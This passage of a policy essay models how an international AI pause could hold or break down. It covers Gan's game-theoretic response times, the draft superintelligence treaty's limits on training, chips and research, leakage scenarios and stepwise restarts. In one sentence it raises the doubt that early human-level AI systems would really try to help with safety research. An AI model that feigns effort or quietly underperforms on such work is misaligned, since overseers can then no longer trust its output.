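The usual overhang argument is about what happens after a pause. Gan's result shows that the same build-up of chips can also end the pause, because it leaves each country less time to react to cheating and so more reason to fear it. Davidson makes the same point without a model, warning that a government that expects a rival to cheat will be tempted to move first.

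### The response time under Plan A

Plan A would leave the two countries much closer together than Gan's leader and follower. China would nearly catch up on compute, and it could read every published algorithm. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but matches the leader's compute would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even on the first day of the pause. No agreement between such rivals would hold at the original cost of inspection.

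If the two countries are exactly level, one that cheats is ahead at once, so the response time is how long it takes to gain a decisive lead. Gan considers the case where this takes a year of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. After two years, the response time falls from 12 months to 3.9. Extending the calculation to five years, the planned length of the expert-level halt, reduces it to about 16 days. But Plan A would slow chip growth considerably by then. With growth of 0.2 factors of ten a year, the response time after five years would still be about 4 months.

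Even that may be too generous, because software would have been restricted since 2030. The supplement's growth rates imply about 1,000 times as much compute by the start of 2035. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would then run 32 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year on 2030 chips would take 12 days. By that measure, the response time would already be very short before the expert-level halt began.

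Gan's result matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The leader recovers because its research is more than seven times as productive as the follower's. A paused country could not count on such a recovery against a rival with similar compute and the same published algorithms.

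Governments could lengthen the response time or work within a shorter one. In Gan's example, if both countries commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If inspectors could not work faster, chips would then have to accumulate more slowly.

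## A treaty that would stop chips and research as well as training

Plan A lets a huge stock of chips build up and relies on a threat to destroy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the full text of a draft treaty that would instead try to keep the stock small by restricting training, chips and research together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it, and they want governments to halt development until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades.

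Scher and colleagues want an early halt, in force before anybody builds AI that can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. An American halt alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese deal without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

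### What the draft restricts

The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training that needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Above 10²² operations |
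| Chip clusters that must be in monitored sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Deadline for registering and moving those clusters | 120 days |
| Notice before a country may withdraw | 12 months |

The ban on new training starts slightly below the size of the training run that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading systems of August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. So a small hidden cluster could run modest experiments but would need a very long time to train a banned model.

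The draft would let factories keep making AI chips if inspectors could track every chip from the production line to a monitored data centre. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also limit yearly output to replacements for ageing chips and a modest expansion. That limit is optional and both countries would have to agree to it, so chips could still accumulate after the treaty takes effect.

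Governments would ban or closely monitor research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

### What would leak and what would decay

Large training runs are the easiest input to stop, because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place. During a halt, engineers would also lose practice at running them. The supply of AI chips is fairly easy to control too, since TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors and ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

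General chip progress would be harder to stop. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips, so manufacturers could keep learning from making phone chips and later apply what they learned to AI chips. Consumer hardware would stay outside the monitored sites, and governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to notice people assembling large clusters from loose chips.

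Small-scale research is the most likely way for AI progress to continue despite the treaty. Barnett estimates that inventing the Transformer took only 1/250 of the computation above which training would need inspectors' approval. Limits on compute could not prevent another such discovery, so the treaty depends on its research ban. Since some methods help mostly at large scale, a method discovered despite the ban might do little during the halt but a great deal after it.

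Leaked methods would also weaken the other limits. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a run of 10²² operations would match today's run of 10²⁴ after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then do in a week what now takes them two years. This hundredfold gain would take more than eight years at half the usual rate of progress, and about 42 years at a tenth of the rate.

Other inputs would decay. The stock of AI chips would shrink if factories stopped replacing them, since chips typically last only a few years. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, many of whom would need other work. Scher and colleagues point to a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar programme for AI researchers would make secret projects less likely, but it could also preserve skills that would help laboratories restart quickly.

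### Ten years with low and high leakage

In the long run, the share of a halt that is erased equals the share of normal input growth that continues during it. The examples below apply this to a ten-year halt, using the growth rates from the calculation for the 2023 open letter. They assume that all inputs return to those rates at the restart and that developers can use everything that built up during the halt.

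| | Without a halt | Low leakage | High leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on compute | 3.8× | 1.05× | 1.5× |
| Yearly growth in chip performance per dollar | 1.3× | None | 1.14× |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.12× | 1.7× |
| Share of normal growth that continues | 100% | 6% | 40% |
| Effective compute built up over ten years | – | 5× | 52,000× |
| Long-run delay, in years | – | 9.4 | 6.0 |
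| Resumption speed if developers use the build-up within a year | – | 1.6 | 5 |

In the low-leakage case, the Council caps chip output, and researchers find new methods at a tenth of the usual pace. In the high-leakage case, chip output keeps rising, while chip performance and algorithms improve at half their usual pace. These rates are assumptions, since nobody knows how well such a treaty would work.

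Milestones that were close when the halt began keep more of their delay. With high leakage, developers restart with a build-up worth four years of normal progress. If a milestone was two years away when the halt began, they would reach it on the day of the restart, eight years late.

Algorithms account for half of the growth in the high-leakage case, so better policing of research would help most there. But a perfect research ban would not be enough if the Council never limited chip output. If spending on chips grew at its full rate and every other input did not grow at all, developers would still erase half of the ten years.

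A harsher treaty could delay AI for longer than the halt itself. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A ten-year halt could then delay AI by about twenty years. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and they think inspectors can verify how people use the chips.

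Slower chip growth would also make the treaty more stable. In Gan's main example, growing compute ends an agreement after 18.9 months. In new calculations that use the chip growth of the low-leakage case and keep Gan's other values, the agreement lasts more than fifty years. With high leakage it lasts less than five years, under half of the ten-year halt. These calculations leave out leaked algorithms, which would shorten the agreement further.

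### Capping chips while software advances

Davidson's article for Forethought suggests the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, no country would have thousands of times more chips than when the deal began.

Davidson also thinks this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that found the new software too hard to make safe could bring more chips into use, though that would take time. Governments that started with Plan A and found they could not deter cheating would have to destroy very valuable data centres and factories. Since governments will know more later about which approach is safer, Davidson leans towards starting with the one that keeps both options open.

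Better software still leaves the danger of a fast intelligence explosion, because it adds automated researchers just as extra chips do. A cap on chips would do most to prevent a sudden burst of progress if the capacity to run experiments limits research more than labor does.

Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Once an algorithm has leaked, governments cannot take it back, which weakens the claim that this approach is easier to reverse. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only with a lot of compute. Companies could also design chips and software together, so the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware.

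Another drawback is that developers with few chips might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson answers that people will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe anyway, and could do so with help from weaker AI they can still understand. He is unsure which approach is safer overall.

Scher and colleagues reject both approaches because restricting only chips or only algorithms lets capability rise through the other. They disagree with Davidson largely about secret projects. Slow software progress would do little to help those projects if new methods worked only in large data centres. But if the methods also worked on a few dozen chips, each improvement would make dangerous training easier to hide, and the stricter treaty would be safer.

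### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could also expose state and commercial secrets. A government that monitors data centres and tracks researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control superintelligence.

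They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and support it only because they think nothing else would work. Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Even so, a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without attracting much notice.

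The inspection rules also have a gap. Every Council member would have to agree to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Their intelligence services would still watch each other, but if one government refused an inspection, the other would have to decide whether to trust it or retaliate.

A shorter pause might be enough if AI could do most of the safety research, which is the main hope behind Plan A and Bostrom's late pause. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve the problem quickly, or that people could be confident those systems were really trying to help. If they are wrong, a halt lasting decades would delay the AI systems that could have done the research needed to end it.

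The treaty's assumptions are also becoming dated. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think people could make substantial progress toward superintelligence just by running existing models. A year later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. The treaty would leave such models in use, so inspectors would have to check whether people were using them for banned research. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting new training. The longer governments wait to adopt the treaty, the more it would also have to restrict the use of AI.

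### Raising the ceiling in steps

A long halt doesn't have to end abruptly. AI Impacts considers a sudden end to a ceiling on training compute plausible "but far from inevitable". Its examples include the law expiring without renewal, a court striking it down, and the government repealing it after a rival's breakthrough.

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting it, but suggest years of proven success in making AI safe and a single, globally monitored project to develop stronger systems, which would have no rival to race. The treaty's technical body could also raise the training limits without a formal amendment, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Governments could therefore restart development in steps under the same agreement.

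The pace they choose determines how long the build-up lasts. If B is the build-up measured in years of normal progress, and s is the resumption speed, each year of development uses up s − 1 years of it, so

years to use up the build-up = B / (s − 1)

In the high-leakage case B is 4. Developers would need four years to use it up at twice the normal pace and eight years at 1.5 times the normal pace. At the normal pace they would never use it up, so the full ten-year delay would remain. A slow restart also preserves more delay at nearby milestones. At 1.5 times the normal pace, a milestone that had been two years away before the halt would be reached 9.3 years late instead of 8.

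A ceiling on training compute would not by itself control the pace of AI progress. After ten years of high leakage, algorithms would be about 240 times as efficient as they were before the pause. The first run at the old limit of 10²⁴ operations would then match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations using the old methods. The treaty could prevent this jump because it allows only approved methods in training runs above 10²² operations. Inspectors could gradually add the accumulated methods to the approved list while raising the compute limit.

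If the approved methods tripled efficiency and the limit rose fivefold each year, progress would return to its normal pace. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would reach 10²⁶ in just under three years. Governments might reasonably allow faster progress at first, while new models were still weaker than those in use before the halt, and then slow it once developers passed that level.

The schedule would be hardest to enforce where countries had built up the most. With high leakage, developers would have over 200 times as much training compute as before the halt, and any country that abandoned the schedule could use its share. With low leakage, the whole build-up is worth only about seven months of normal progress, so even a restart with no schedule would cause a fairly small jump.
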